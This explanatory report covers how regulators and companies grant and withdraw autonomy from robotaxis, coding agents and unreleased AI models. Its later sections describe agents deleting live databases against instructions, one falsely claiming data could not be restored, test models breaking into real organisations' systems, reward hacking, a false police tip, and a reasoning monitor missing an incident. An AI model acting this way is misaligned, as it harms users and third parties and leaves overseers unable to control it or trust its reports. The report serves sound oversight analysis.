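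Cruise hired the law firm Quinn Emanuel to investigate. The firm reported in January 2024 that about 100 Cruise employees had known about the dragging before the company met regulators. According to the report, staff had planned to play the whole video and let officials draw their own conclusions, but a poor internet connection interrupted it and nobody described the dragging aloud, so officials left without learning the most important fact about the crash. The firm did not find that Cruise had set out to deceive anyone, and blamed poor leadership and an adversarial attitude towards regulators. The finding on intent should be treated with caution because Cruise was the firm's client.

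The DMV could have suspended Cruise for unsafe driving alone. In 2021 it acted against Pony.ai, another developer, after one of its test cars hit a road divider and a traffic sign. A rounding discrepancy had made the software miscalculate the car's location and shut down, and the car crashed within 2.5 seconds. The California State Assembly mentions no concealment in that case. The Cruise fault was much more serious, and every Cruise car ran the same software.

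Cruise's incomplete disclosure probably did more than the pullover behaviour to keep it off the road after the suspension. Engineers could change the pullover behaviour in weeks. But the DMV relied on companies to report how their cars behaved, so it now had reason to doubt Cruise's other assurances, and more test miles could not settle that doubt. The timing of the suspension doesn't show which ground mattered more, because it came 11 days after the DMV received the full video, which was evidence for both.

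The later penalties were mostly about disclosure. Cruise agreed to pay $112,500 to settle with the CPUC, $1.5 million to NHTSA and $500,000 under an agreement with federal prosecutors, all over incomplete or false accounts of the crash. These sums were trivial compared with the more than $10 billion GM had spent on Cruise. GM stopped funding the robotaxi service in December 2024 and redirected the technology to driver assistance in its own cars. It cited growing competition and the cost of expanding, so the suspension may have hastened a decision GM would have made anyway.

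### Waymo's expansion

Waymo expanded its paid service in stages. For each stage, the DMV had to approve the area, and then the CPUC had to approve an updated passenger safety plan.

| DMV approval | Area | CPUC approval |
|---|---|---|
| Before August 2023 | San Francisco and part of San Mateo County | 10 August 2023 |
| 11 January 2024 | Parts of the Los Angeles area and more of the San Francisco Peninsula | 1 March 2024 |
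| 17 March 2025 | More of the Peninsula, including San José | 19 May 2025 |
| 21 November 2025 | The whole Bay Area, Sacramento and nearly all of Southern California | 14 August 2026 |

The last of these areas reaches the Mexican border, according to CBS News. The CPUC's approval took almost nine months, partly because Waymo didn't apply until late January and partly because staff asked for more detail about children riding alone and about major disruptions.

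All these approvals widened the conditions in which Waymo's cars could operate, and the cars had been able to run without anyone at the wheel since the first approval. Waymo opened new areas more slowly than its permits allowed and began offering freeway trips to the public only in November 2025. *Waymo expands driverless robotaxi service to 3 major US cities* (Compton, 2026) reports that public openings in San Diego, Denver and Tampa brought the service to 14 cities. In October 2026 Waymo added nearly 250 square miles in five places, three of them in California (Lambert, 2026, *Waymo adds nearly 250 square miles of robotaxi coverage in 5 cities*).

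### How safe are Waymo's cars?

Waymo has much better evidence on crashes than Tesla, because nobody sits at the wheel to correct its cars and it compares similar kinds of crash. In a peer-reviewed paper in *Traffic Injury Prevention* in 2025, Kusano and colleagues, who work for Waymo, compared its cars' crash rate with that of human drivers in the same areas. The Waymo data covered 56.7 million driverless miles in Phoenix, San Francisco, Los Angeles and Austin up to January 2025. The human crash rate came mainly from police reports.

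| Type of crash | Reduction compared with human drivers | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Any with a suspected serious injury or death | 85% | 39% to 99% |
| Between vehicles at junctions, with any reported injury | 96% | 87% to 99% |
| Between vehicles at junctions, with an airbag deployed | 91% | 76% to 98% |

The first interval is wide because serious crashes are rare, but even its lower end is a substantial improvement.

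Critics point out that the researchers work for the company. The human benchmark also includes drunk, tired and very young drivers, as well as old cars. A sober professional in a new car would be harder to beat, which matters if robotaxis mainly replace taxis. The researchers also raised the human injury rate to account for crashes not reported to the police. If a third of human injury crashes go unreported, removing this correction would only reduce a 96% advantage to about 94%.

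A more important limitation is that the study covered ordinary streets, before Waymo offered freeway rides to the public. It also counted only crashes, so a car that drives through a group of road workers without touching anyone adds safe miles to its record.

Waymo now claims 95% fewer crashes causing serious injury or death over more than 270 million miles, though Focal News could not verify the figure (*California DMV Bars Waymo Robotaxis From All Freeways, Citing Safety Hazards*, 2026). The evidence that Waymo's cars injure fewer people is strong, but the evidence about deaths alone is still limited, because that distance is slightly short of the 275 million miles that Kalra and Paddock calculated a fleet with no deaths would need.

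### Recalls instead of suspensions

Waymo's cars have also made repeated mistakes that injury statistics largely miss. Roads & Bridges' *Why Did Waymo Pull Its Robotaxis Off Highways?* reports six recalls. They covered low-speed collisions with gates, chains and utility poles, and trouble with towed vehicles, flooded roads, construction zones and stopped school buses.

American drivers must stop for a school bus that has its red lights flashing and its stop sign out. By the end of 2025, the Austin school district had recorded Waymo cars driving past such buses about 20 times. Several of these incidents happened after Waymo updated its software to fix the problem. The district asked Waymo to stay off the roads while children were getting on and off buses, but Waymo declined. Waymo issued a recall in December.

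As with Tesla's recalls, the remedy was new software, so the cars stayed in service. NHTSA does not have to approve the new version before Waymo uses it. Both NHTSA and the NTSB opened inquiries after a Waymo car struck a child near a school in January 2026.

The DMV had little reason to take stronger action over the buses. The recorded Austin cases were outside its jurisdiction, and until April 2026 using its formal powers would have stopped the whole driverless service. If Waymo's cars injure fewer people than human drivers do, suspending all of them over one fault could have led to more injuries.

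Waymo's fleet also proved vulnerable to common-cause failure, in which one event disrupts many cars at once. During a power cut in San Francisco on 20 December 2025, traffic signals went out and Waymo's cars stopped for two minutes or more 1,593 times. The remote staff had too many cars to deal with. Emergency dispatchers called the company 31 times to get cars moved, and one call was on hold for 53 minutes. According to the California State Assembly, the mayor eventually contacted Waymo's chief executive personally. Human drivers also cope badly with dark signals, but they don't rely on a shared remote support team. Waymo later updated its software for blackouts.

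### Restricting part of a fleet

The rules of 28 April 2026 gave the California DMV measures stronger than a request but short of a full suspension. It can now limit a company's fleet size, locations, speed or hours, restrict the weather in which its cars operate, or require a person on board, according to its *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026). To have a restriction lifted, the company submits data showing how it has dealt with the problem.

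Other provisions respond to the disruption in San Francisco. Companies must answer emergency crews within 30 seconds and direct their cars out of a closed emergency area within two minutes of an official message. They must also report every car that gets stuck in a traffic lane and needs a person to drive or retrieve it. The DMV previously learned of many of these incidents from social media and the news. Police can issue a notice when a driverless car breaks a traffic law, but the notice carries no specified penalty.

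On 18 May, cars in Waymo's freeway service drove into active construction zones in the Bay Area. Waymo paused freeway trips nationwide that week, telling SFist (2026) and others that it needed to put recent technical lessons into its software. In June it recalled nearly 4,000 cars and told NHTSA that its cars had entered closed freeway work zones more than a dozen times. It resumed freeway trips in late July after updating the software.

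On 5 November three Waymos entered a construction closure on Route 101 near Burlingame. The next day another tried to pass highway patrol cars that were deliberately slowing traffic on Interstate 280. Potter's *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents* describes an officer swerving in front of it. On 11 November the DMV barred Waymo from driverless service and driverless testing on every freeway in the state. In KQED's *‘Hazard to Public Safety’*, a spokesman said the November incidents followed restrictions and corrective actions imposed after the incidents in May.

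Nobody was hurt, and Waymo reported no collisions on Route 101. The DMV nonetheless called the freeway operations an imminent hazard, because people and equipment were in the zones that the cars kept entering. Acting on near misses was reasonable, since waiting for a crash would have meant waiting for a worker to be hit. But the DMV did not say how often Waymos entered closures per mile, or how often human drivers do, so its announcement doesn't show whether Waymos are worse than people at avoiding them. Its stronger argument was that the fault had recurred after Waymo tried to fix it.

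Waymo then paused freeway trips in its other markets too, although the DMV's order applied only in California. It still provided more than half a million trips a week on ordinary streets. To return to California's freeways, it must show that its cars can detect and respond to construction zones, emergency vehicles and other situations within their approved operating conditions (MyNewsLA's *DMV Grounds Waymo Robotaxis on California Freeways, Including LA* (2026)). As of mid-November, the DMV had not published a timetable or a failure rate that Waymo must meet, and Waymo was still testing on freeways with specialists at the wheel. Since the Burlingame incident came more than three months after the July restart, a few weeks of ordinary driving without an incident would be poor evidence that the new fix works. Tests that deliberately send the cars towards many different closures would be more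 convincing.

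## Coding agents: how users and companies grant and take back permissions

Waymo needs two state agencies to approve each expansion of its paid service in California. A programmer can give a coding agent more autonomy, or take it back, by changing a setting, and no regulator reviews the decision. Until recently individual users and their employers made most of these choices, but in August 2026 Anthropic began changing the default for them.

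### From approving every action to approving none

The AI model in a coding agent proposes an action, such as editing a file or running a command, then receives the result and proposes another. Permission settings determine which actions wait for a person's approval. Anthropic's *Choose a permission mode* lists six settings for Claude Code.

| Setting | What the agent may do without asking |
|---|---|
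| Manual | Read files in its working folders |
| Accept edits | Also edit, move and copy files |
| Plan | Read files and run low-risk commands while preparing a plan |
| Auto | Anything that an automated check allows |
| Don't ask | Read files and use tools the user has approved in advance, with everything else refused |
| Bypass permissions | Almost anything |

Users can add rules that allow or forbid particular commands. A rule that forbids a command applies in every setting, including bypass.

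Rules that approve commands in advance can make manual approval much weaker than its name suggests. Anthropic found that by June 2026, 49.5% of people using Claude Code from the command line had written at least one such rule. Many of these rules let the agent run any Python or JavaScript program, which can do nearly anything the user can. A quarter of interactive sessions started in bypass mode.

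A sandbox limits an agent's authority by having the computer's operating system restrict which files the agent's commands can change and which internet addresses they can reach (Anthropic, *Beyond permission prompts*, 2025). The limits also cover any script or program that a command starts. The file and network limits are both necessary, because an agent with free network access could send out passwords it had read, and one with free access to files could alter the system to escape the network limits.

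Because the sandbox limits the damage an agent can do, users can let the agent run with fewer interruptions. Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products* reports that the sandbox cut permission prompts by 84%. But Claude Code's built-in sandbox covers only shell commands, not the agent's file-editing tools. Anthropic also warns that an agent with any network access can still leak what it can read, and that an agent can still damage a project it is allowed to edit.

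### What Anthropic measured in February 2026

Anthropic's February study covered millions of interactions, which Claude classified so that staff did not have to read them. The researchers could follow whole sessions in Claude Code and see how users' habits differed with experience. But they did not assign users to settings, and people use Claude Code overwhelmingly for software.

In the study, use of full auto-approve rose with experience, from about 20% of sessions to over 40% by 750 sessions. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns, compared with 5% among users with around ten sessions. A turn is the stretch of work between a user's message and the agent's next stop. Between October 2025 and January 2026, the longest turns grew from under 25 minutes to over 45.

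The third trend concerns only about one turn in a thousand. The median turn stayed close to 45 seconds. The longest turns also became somewhat shorter after mid-January, while the number of users was doubling.

Anthropic suggests that users gradually come to trust the agent, stop approving each action, and intervene when something goes wrong. The longest turns lengthened smoothly, without jumps when new models came out, so better models alone probably don't explain the change. Among Anthropic's own staff, the agent's success rate on the hardest tasks doubled between August and December 2025, while interventions fell from 5.4 to 3.3 per session. This is the best evidence that the extra freedom was justified, because it includes a measure of results. But Claude judged which tasks had succeeded, and Anthropic's engineers are not typical users.

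### Earned trust, habit or self-selection?

Self-selection could explain the whole rise in auto-approval. The figures cover people who signed up after 19 September 2025, so anyone who had reached 750 sessions when the study came out in February had averaged about five a day. Few newcomers become such heavy users. If one newcomer in five always used auto-approve, the rest never did, and the first group was three times as likely to reach 750 sessions, auto-approvers would make up 43% of the users who reached 750 sessions without anyone changing their mind.

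A survey of 203 developers gives this explanation some support. Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026), in *From Delegation to Action Approval*, found that the autonomy developers gave agents varied much more between developers than between activities. If developers were carefully matching trust to ability, autonomy would probably depend more on how well the agent does each task. The survey relied on volunteers' descriptions of their own habits, and the researchers discarded nearly two thirds of the submissions, many because people had answered too quickly.

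*Habituation at the Gate* (Yu, Jia and colleagues, 2026) partly avoided the selection problem by comparing earlier and later reviews by the same 400 programmers, who repeatedly checked code that agents had submitted to public projects. Approvals rose from 30.1% to 36.8%, and comments per review fell by 22% between the reviewers' first and latest reviews. The agents' submissions had not become smaller, and approval of code written by people fell over the same period.

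The researchers think habit explains this better than earned trust, because reviewers seemed to be inspecting less. However, reviewers who find fewer faults also have less to comment on. The study didn't measure the code's quality, and the agents received updates during those months, so reviewers may have approved more because the code was better. The study also concerns finished code, which people may check more carefully than an agent's individual actions. Among developers in the survey by Wu and colleagues who carefully reviewed most or all of the agent's code, 61% still often approved some type of action without looking closely.

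The evidence for fatigue is more direct. In the experiment that Anthropic commissioned, testers refused about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session and 5% later. Fatigue therefore weakened a safeguard that already let most dangerous commands through. In a much smaller study, *Options, Not Clicks* (2026), only 3 of 16 participants said they read prompts carefully, and 13 used "Always Allow" just to stop them appearing.

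Users reject 39% of the plans Claude Code presents but only 3% of its permission prompts. Plans may be wrong more often, and they may also be easier to judge, because a plan describes what the agent intends to do, while a prompt may show one obscure command out of hundreds.

Interruptions may have risen partly for reasons other than careful monitoring. Users in manual mode can stop an action by refusing it at the prompt, so those who turn prompts off have to interrupt more often to have the same control. Not all interruptions were about mistakes, either. According to Anthropic, 32% supplied missing technical context or corrections, and 17% came when Claude was slow, stuck or doing too much. Experienced users may also set harder tasks, which need more help.

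These findings suggest that trust, self-selection and fatigue all contribute to the increase, but the February data are not enough to separate their effects. New users also started in manual mode, so some of the increase may come from people discovering a setting they would have preferred from the beginning. To test for earned trust, researchers would need to follow the same users and check whether they give the agent more freedom on tasks where it has done well, and less after it fails.

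People lose little safety by turning on auto-approve if they were catching only one dangerous command in twenty. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents damaging files and found that auto-approval had played a part in 80 of them, or 28%. Roughly the same share of Claude Code sessions run with auto-approve on. The comparison is crude because the reports are not a random sample, but they don't show that auto-approve is more dangerous than clicking through prompts.

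### Auto mode: a second model as the approver

Anthropic responded to approval fatigue by having another AI model handle the approvals. *How we built Claude Code auto mode* (March 2026) reports that users had been accepting 93% of prompts. Their clicks therefore rarely changed what the agent did, but this does not prove that they were careless, since most actions are harmless.

Auto mode lets the agent read files and edit those inside the project without a check. For other actions, such as shell commands, the second model first runs a fast filter to flag any that might be dangerous, then reasons about the flagged ones before allowing or blocking them. It receives the user's messages and the agent's proposed actions, but not the agent's explanations, because they might lead it to a bad decision. It also doesn't receive the web pages and files the agent has read, since an attacker could have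 planted instructions in them.

When auto mode blocks an action, the agent must look for a safer way to do the task. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, the system refers the decision to a person. A wrong block therefore usually adds one retry.

Anthropic tested auto mode on 10,000 ordinary actions by its employees and on 52 real cases in which Claude had overreached. In one typical case, a user asked Claude to clean up old branches, which are separate lines of work on a project, and it tried to delete shared copies as well. Auto mode wrongly blocked 0.4% of the ordinary actions and missed 17% of the overreaching ones. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, auto mode detected the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had agreed to it.

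The fast filter alone missed only about 7% of the actions it should have blocked, but it also blocked 8.5% of ordinary actions. Adding the second step leads to more misses but far fewer pointless blocks. This is a reasonable compromise if irritated users would otherwise switch to bypass, but a poor one for a user who would have read each prompt carefully.

A miss rate of 17% of 52 corresponds to nine misses, which is too few to pin the rate down. If the true miss rate is p, the rate observed in 52 cases will fall within 1.96 standard errors of p about 95% of the time. The interval of plausible rates therefore contains every p for which

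|9/52 − p| ≤ 1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/52)

Solving this gives a range from 9.4% to 29.7%. To check, the right-hand side is 7.9 percentage points at p = 9.4% and 12.4 points at p = 29.7%, which match the distances of those two values from the observed 17.3%. Auto mode might therefore miss between about one in eleven and three in ten overreaching actions.

That range accounts only for chance variation. The 52 cases came from sessions in which an employee had refused the action or someone had flagged it later, so the sample excludes any overreach that nobody noticed. Anthropic also used these cases to tune the fast filter, which may make the result look better than it should.

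Later tests produced very different miss rates, mostly because they used different kinds of danger.

| Test | Dangerous actions missed |
|---|---|
| Real overreaching actions, March 2026 | 17% |
| Artificial attempts to leak data, March 2026 | 5.7% |
| Tasks with deliberately vague limits, April 2026 | 81% |
| Dangerous commands planted in the tester study, August 2026 | 11% |
| Apollo Research's artificial attacks, August 2026 | 7%, down from 12% before improvements |

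The 81% comes from *Measuring the Permission Gate* (Ji, Li and colleagues, 2026). The researchers wrote tasks in which the user's aim was clear but the instructions did not settle how far the agent could go. More than a third of the agent's 253 actions were edits to project files, which auto mode does not check. Even among the 160 actions it did check, auto mode missed 70% of those that went too far and blocked 32% of the acceptable ones. The researchers chose hard cases on purpose and do not regard their result as contradicting Anthropic's 17%. Their result does show that auto mode's reliability depends heavily on how clearly the user has set limits.

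A command can look harmless but run a tool that contains hidden harmful code. *Shall We Approve?* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested six existing approval systems on such commands, and they allowed the harm in 35% to 94% of tasks.

Auto mode did better than ordinary users in the August results. Human testers caught only six of the 116 planted commands that auto mode missed, so an inattentive reviewer would add very little as a second check. Anthropic also examined real sessions that its safety systems had flagged. Serious harm that the user had not explicitly asked for appeared in 6.3% of those with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode. This second comparison is less convincing because users choose the setting, and those who follow Anthropic's advice to review high-stakes production changes themselves do their riskiest work in manual mode.

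Based on this evidence, Anthropic made auto mode the default for individual and team plans from 14 August. Newer versions also start in auto mode on other plans, unless the user or the company has chosen another mode. Anthropic sells the product and made this decision alone, though it paid outside firms to attack the system and published its miss rates.

### Where companies still keep a person

Some companies grant autonomy by type of task. *Running auto mode in production* (Vorwerck, 2026) describes three satisfied Anthropic customers, all of whom restrict the agent's autonomy for some tasks. An engineer at Nuro, a self-driving technology company, uses auto mode for all his coding but checks each review the agent writes of a colleague's code before it goes out. A manager at Garner Health has configured auto mode not to approve emails or chat messages. A cloud engineer at the software company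 Gusto turns auto mode off when working on live infrastructure and checks each call by hand.

All three kept a person in control where a mistake would affect other people or be hard to undo. The developers in the survey by Wu and colleagues had similar priorities. When asked what would persuade them to grant agents more autonomy, more than half wanted firm limits on the agents, the ability to observe them, or the ability to reverse their actions.

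### Replit, Amazon and PocketOS

In July 2025 Jason Lemkin, a software investor, was building an application with an agent from Replit, a company that sells online programming tools. The agent deleted his live database although he had told it to make no more changes. It then told him, wrongly, that he could not restore the data. Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, apologised and announced that the company would automatically separate development databases from live ones, a change that reduced the agent's authority. Replit also promised a mode in which the agent could plan but not act, which gave users a way to reduce its autonomy.

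Amazon's case is more disputed. In December 2025, engineers at its cloud business, AWS, let the company's Kiro agent make changes to a live system. Engadget's *13-hour AWS outage reportedly caused by Amazon's own AI tools* cites a Financial Times report, based on four people familiar with the matter, that the agent chose to "delete and recreate the environment". The 13-hour interruption affected one cost-tracking service for customers in one region in China.

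Amazon blamed user error. It said that Kiro asks for authorisation by default, that the engineer had broader permissions than expected, and that any tool or manual action could have caused the same problem. According to The Decoder's *AWS AI coding tool decided to "delete and recreate" a customer-facing system*, the Financial Times reported that AWS gave its AI tools the same permissions as the engineers using them, and that nobody else had to approve the change.

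These accounts agree that the main fault was too much authority. Amazon is right that a person with the same permissions could have deleted the system. But an engineer would probably have hesitated before deleting a live service to make a routine change, so excessive permissions are more dangerous when an agent holds them. Amazon responded by making peer review mandatory for access to live systems, so engineers could no longer change them alone, with or without an agent.

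A separate dispute followed in March 2026, after four serious failures on Amazon's retail site in one week. Press reports described a new rule requiring senior engineers to sign off on AI-assisted changes. *Amazon puts humans further back in the loop* (Roytburg, 2026) cites an internal note in which a senior vice-president promised "controlled friction" for changes to the most critical parts of the shop. Amazon denied adding new approval requirements for engineers using AI tools. Both accounts could be true if the extra checks applied to every critical change, whether or not AI was used, but outsiders cannot tell without seeing the internal rules.

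Amazon said that only one of the retail incidents involved AI, in which an engineer followed bad advice that an agent had drawn from an outdated internal wiki. Permission settings could not have prevented this incident, because a person took the action.

The PocketOS case shows how little time a person may have to step in. In April 2026 an agent in the coding tool Cursor, running on Claude Opus 4.6, deleted the database of PocketOS, which makes software for car rental firms. Mallett (2026) reports in *An AI Agent Wiped a Company Database* that the deletion took nine seconds and caused a 30-hour outage, though the company recovered its data two days later. The agent was trying to fix a mismatch in login credentials, and its instructions prohibited destructive actions without explicit permission. When the founder, Jer Crane, asked for an explanation, the agent listed the rules it had broken,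 though a model's account of its own reasons is weak evidence of why it acted.

Mallett describes the recovery but does not mention PocketOS or Cursor withdrawing any permission afterwards. Closer monitoring would not have been enough, because even an experienced user who interrupts often is unlikely to read, understand and stop a command within nine seconds. The written prohibition did not help either, because nothing enforced it. Washington's metro similarly banned automatic driving for years but left the controls unlocked. An account without permission to delete the database would have prevented the deletion, whatever command the agent issued.

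## AI laboratories that withdrew access from their own models in 2026

AI companies grant permissions to their own models long before customers do. During training and testing, staff decide which systems an unreleased model can reach and how closely to watch it. In 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI withdrew some of these permissions after models under test broke into real organisations' computers. Each company decided for itself what to stop and when to restart.

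### Tests that reached real systems

On 21 July OpenAI disclosed that several of its models had escaped an isolated test environment and entered the live systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Anthropic then reviewed 141,006 of its cybersecurity test runs. Its *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that in six of those runs Claude models had gained unauthorised access to three organisations. The models' instructions described a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error at an outside testing company had left the models connected to the internet.

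In one incident, Claude Mythos 5 put harmful software on a public repository, where it stayed for about an hour and ran on 15 real systems. In another, Claude Opus 4.7 concluded that its target was a real company and continued. Separately, the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, reported on 4 August that Mythos 5 had taken unauthorised actions on the live internet. The institute had deliberately given it internet access for that test.

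Anthropic at first described its three incidents as closer to an operational failure than a fault in the models. In September it disclosed a fourth, from January, and revised that diagnosis. It now thought the models had dismissed good evidence that the systems were real and had recklessly pursued their task despite the possible harm. The revision affects what a safe restart requires, because closing the connection fixes a configuration error but does not correct a model's recklessness, which would persist in the next test.

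### What Anthropic stopped and what it restarted

Anthropic stopped all its cybersecurity evaluations on 23 July, the day it found the first suspicious runs in its review. It also paused higher-risk training environments for unreleased models. Training environments are practice tasks with a scoring system, and training makes the model more likely to repeat whatever scores well. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), published on 31 August, sets out most of the conditions below.

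| What Anthropic stopped | Condition for restarting | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Changes to training environments, for about a month from April | A common specification and a new review process | Flagged environments returned once fixed |
| Its own cybersecurity evaluations, briefly from July | Real-time monitoring and stronger isolation | Resumed by 31 August |
| Outside evaluations of unreleased models, from July | Testers' commitment to a set of safety practices | Resumed by 31 August |
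| Higher-risk training environments, for several weeks in summer | Real-time monitoring, plus manual review or an updated monitor for some | Most training resumed, but some environments were still paused on 31 August |
| Live internet access in internal evaluations, from October | Confirmation of security and monitoring measures | Apparently still suspended in early December |

The new monitor checks for attempts to escape a test environment and for unexpected internet access. It blocks these actions before they run, ends the task and alerts a person. Anthropic also searched recent transcripts while the evaluations were paused. It found configuration errors that models had made use of, but none that had led to a break-in outside the test environment.

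Outside testers who run unreleased models with reduced safeguards now have to isolate each test from the internet by default and verify the isolation before every evaluation. They should first have the model try to escape, under close supervision, and confirm that the task has a solution, because models often look for other routes when the intended one is missing. Each prompt must state which systems are off limits, and a monitor must watch the model continuously and end any run that crosses those limits. The conditions are sensible, but Anthropic describes them as commitments by the testers and doesn't say who will check compliance.

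Anthropic also tested its monitors on the three incidents it had studied in depth. The live monitor reliably detected the behaviour. Another monitor, which reads a model's reasoning afterwards, would have missed the Mythos 5 case because it classified everything as simulated based on that reasoning. The automated check in Claude Code's auto mode would have blocked two of the three incidents. A new monitor must at least detect past incidents, but doing so is weak evidence that it would detect different kinds of incident.

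The stronger argument for restarting is that a model isolated from the internet cannot break into anything on it. A record of runs without incidents could eventually support this. Six of the 141,006 runs were bad, or about one in 23,500, so by the 3/n rule Anthropic would need about 70,000 comparable runs without an incident to show that the rate had fallen. That is feasible for a company that runs thousands of these tests. But four of the six bad runs repeated the same exercise, so they were not independent, and the number needed is higher.

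### The spring freeze

Anthropic had already withdrawn some training permissions before the July discoveries. In February it discarded three days of training on Claude Mythos Preview after seeing signs of reward hacking, in which a model finds ways to score well without doing the task properly, such as writing notes to an imaginary reviewer. Anthropic restarted from a version saved before the habit appeared and changed the training environments that had encouraged it.

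By spring, Anthropic staff were creating training environments faster than they could check them. Some training runs had also accidentally trained the model on its own written reasoning, which could teach a model to hide what it is doing. In April the company therefore froze all changes to its production environments for about a month and rebuilt the system behind them. During the freeze it flagged more than 10% of the environments for reward hacking, broken tasks or configuration errors. Each of these had to be fixed and recertified before it could be used in another training run.

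To see what faulty environments could do, Anthropic trained a model on 80 environments known to be vulnerable to reward hacking. In simulations, the resulting model broke out of its test environment, attacked other systems and tampered with its own scoring. Anthropic's released models did not misbehave to the same degree. The experiment is good evidence that faulty environments can produce dangerous behaviour, but it used them in a concentrated form, so it doesn't measure how much the freeze helped.

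The freeze also did not fix a weakness in human review. Anthropic found that reviewers had sometimes dismissed correct warnings as false alarms, leaving flawed environments in use. Programmers make much the same mistake when they click through permission prompts. Anthropic is now tightening the criteria for dismissing a warning.

### The internet suspension in October

On 9 October 2026, in *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use*, Anthropic disclosed cases in which Claude ran commands on a server, submitted sensitive forms or got around restrictions on data and web access. Some of these cases involved US government websites. Anthropic judged the harm minimal and the behaviour much less severe than the earlier break-ins.

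The cases described in October were more worrying for their setting than for the damage they caused. They arose during ordinary work such as web searches, scientific analysis and filling in forms, according to *Anthropic이 공개한, Claude 모델 평가 중 발생한 4가지 의도치 않은 행동들에 대한* (2026), a summary on a Korean developers' forum. In September Anthropic had called the earlier misbehaviour unlikely in ordinary use, when nobody has told Claude to carry out a cyberattack. Anthropic thought clearer instructions might have prevented some of the October cases, but acknowledged that real users give vague instructions every day.

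In one July case, Claude Haiku 4.5 sent a false tip about unsolved murders to a Philadelphia police website. Fortune reported in October that the police called the two-month delay in detecting and reporting it "unacceptable". Anthropic had admitted in August that it generally reviewed only a sample of evaluation transcripts, after the fact. That helps explain the delay, but the police could have spent those two months pursuing a false lead.

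Anthropic responded by turning off live internet access in all its internal evaluations until it could confirm that its security and monitoring measures were in place. This sharply reduces what the models are allowed to do, but it also makes the tests less realistic, because tests on copies of websites may miss what a model would do on real ones. As of early December, Anthropic does not appear to have announced that it had restored access.

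### OpenAI's pauses and a shelved model

OpenAI paused reinforcement learning, the trial-and-error stage of training, for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. It also kept its largest planned training run on hold while it ran smaller tests, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Slows AI Development After Hugging Face Breach*. Constellation Research's *OpenAI* reports that the aim was to meet standards for alignment, security and monitoring.

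The company also set a rule for future pauses. New monitoring tools should alert staff within 30 minutes of detecting worrying activity, and staff must pause the training run or evaluation if they cannot establish within another 30 minutes that the alert is false (Fortune, 2026). A later article, *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks* (Nolan, 2026), calls this pause automatic. Whether it is automatic matters because a rule that relies on staff to stop a run can fail if they hesitate. OpenAI had some experience of such delay, and admitted that early signals "could have triggered an earlier response" (Axios, *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach*, 2026).

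Even if everyone follows the rule, an hour may pass between detection and a pause. Mythos 5's harmful software was public for only about an hour, so a pause could have come too late. But the runs behind Anthropic's four incidents each lasted roughly 10 to 34 hours, and a pause within an hour of the first warning could have prevented much of what followed. Anthropic's approach of blocking an action before it runs is better when a single action can do serious harm, provided the monitor recognises the action as harmful.

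Reuters, citing The Wall Street Journal, reported on 28 September that OpenAI had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, a finished model it had planned to release in October. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's safety chief, said the model had fallen short of company standards in alignment tests. The Journal reported that it was more deceptive and had more trouble staying within authorised tasks. OpenAI released a later model, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November.

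OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra before the public had access to it, so this was not a revocation. The model failed a requirement for release, and OpenAI's decision not to release it suggests that the requirement had some effect. But OpenAI set the standard, ran the tests and judged the result, so outsiders would need to see the standard and the scores to tell how strict the requirement was.

### A 14-day wait before capabilities research

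Most of these pauses followed something going wrong, but Anthropic announced one as a precaution. On 30 November, its chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that the company would, as an experiment, wait 14 days before using each new frontier model for capabilities research, meaning work to make future models more powerful. He also said Anthropic would delay training its next model by at least six weeks, and that no incident had prompted the delay.

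The wait gives staff time to notice problems before a new model begins to influence its successors, but its value depends on how quickly staff can find those problems. Anthropic took about two months to detect and report the false police tip, about three months to discover the earliest incidents it disclosed in July, which dated from April, and about seven months to discover the January incident. A 14-day wait would have ended well before any of these discoveries. It could work much better with the new real-time monitors, but a fixed period is a weaker safeguard than a requirement to complete particular tests.

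### The model disabled after a government order

In June Anthropic withdrew two models, Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5, from the public. PBS journalists Sy and Hudgins attributed the withdrawal to a White House security directive and called the government's move unprecedented. Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, issued the formal order on 12 June, barring foreign nationals from using the models. According to The Irish Times (2026), Anthropic said the "net effect" was that it had to switch them off everywhere, including in the United States. It presumably had no quick way to separate foreign users from Americans.

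The concern was that people might misuse the models, not that the models had acted on their own. AP's *Trump administration lifts restrictions on Anthropic's Claude models after cybersecurity alarm* (2026) traces this concern to researchers at Amazon, who had found a way past Fable 5's safeguards that let the model find, and potentially exploit, software flaws. Anthropic complied but disputed the risk. According to DW, the company said that its own tests had found only a few minor, already known flaws, and that applying the same standard across the industry would halt new releases.

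Politics may have played a part, because Anthropic had already fallen out with the government over military uses of its models. But OpenAI also restricted GPT-5.6 Sol at the administration's request that month, which suggests the concern about cyberattacks extended beyond Anthropic's models.

The government restored access in stages. In late June, according to Fortune (2026), it let Anthropic release Mythos 5 to "certain trusted partners", and Lutnick cited "significant progress" on the risks. It lifted the controls on 30 June, 18 days after imposing them, and Fable 5 returned to general use the next day. AP reported that Mythos 5 was still limited to US organisations the government had approved. MeriTalk reports that Anthropic had agreed to strengthen its safeguards against cyber misuse and work more closely with the government. "Significant progress" is a much vaguer condition than the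 engine shutdown rates the FAA publishes for twin-engine airliners.

### How much can outsiders verify?

Outsiders would probably not have known about most of Anthropic's incidents if the company had stayed silent. The two affected organisations that it had reached by 30 July had not noticed the break-ins. The repository's security systems had removed the harmful software automatically, but this did not reveal its source. Anthropic had commercial reasons to keep quiet, which makes its admissions more credible than its assurances that the problems are under control.

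Anthropic's corrections show why a first account needs checking. In July the company described it as encouraging that its newest model had stopped after realising that a target was real. When researchers later reran the model from points in that transcript, it usually continued the attack, so the good outcome may have been luck. After discovering the fourth incident, Anthropic widened its search to about 481 million transcripts and found no others as severe. It also published the full Mythos 5 transcript so that others can examine the case it considers most worrying.

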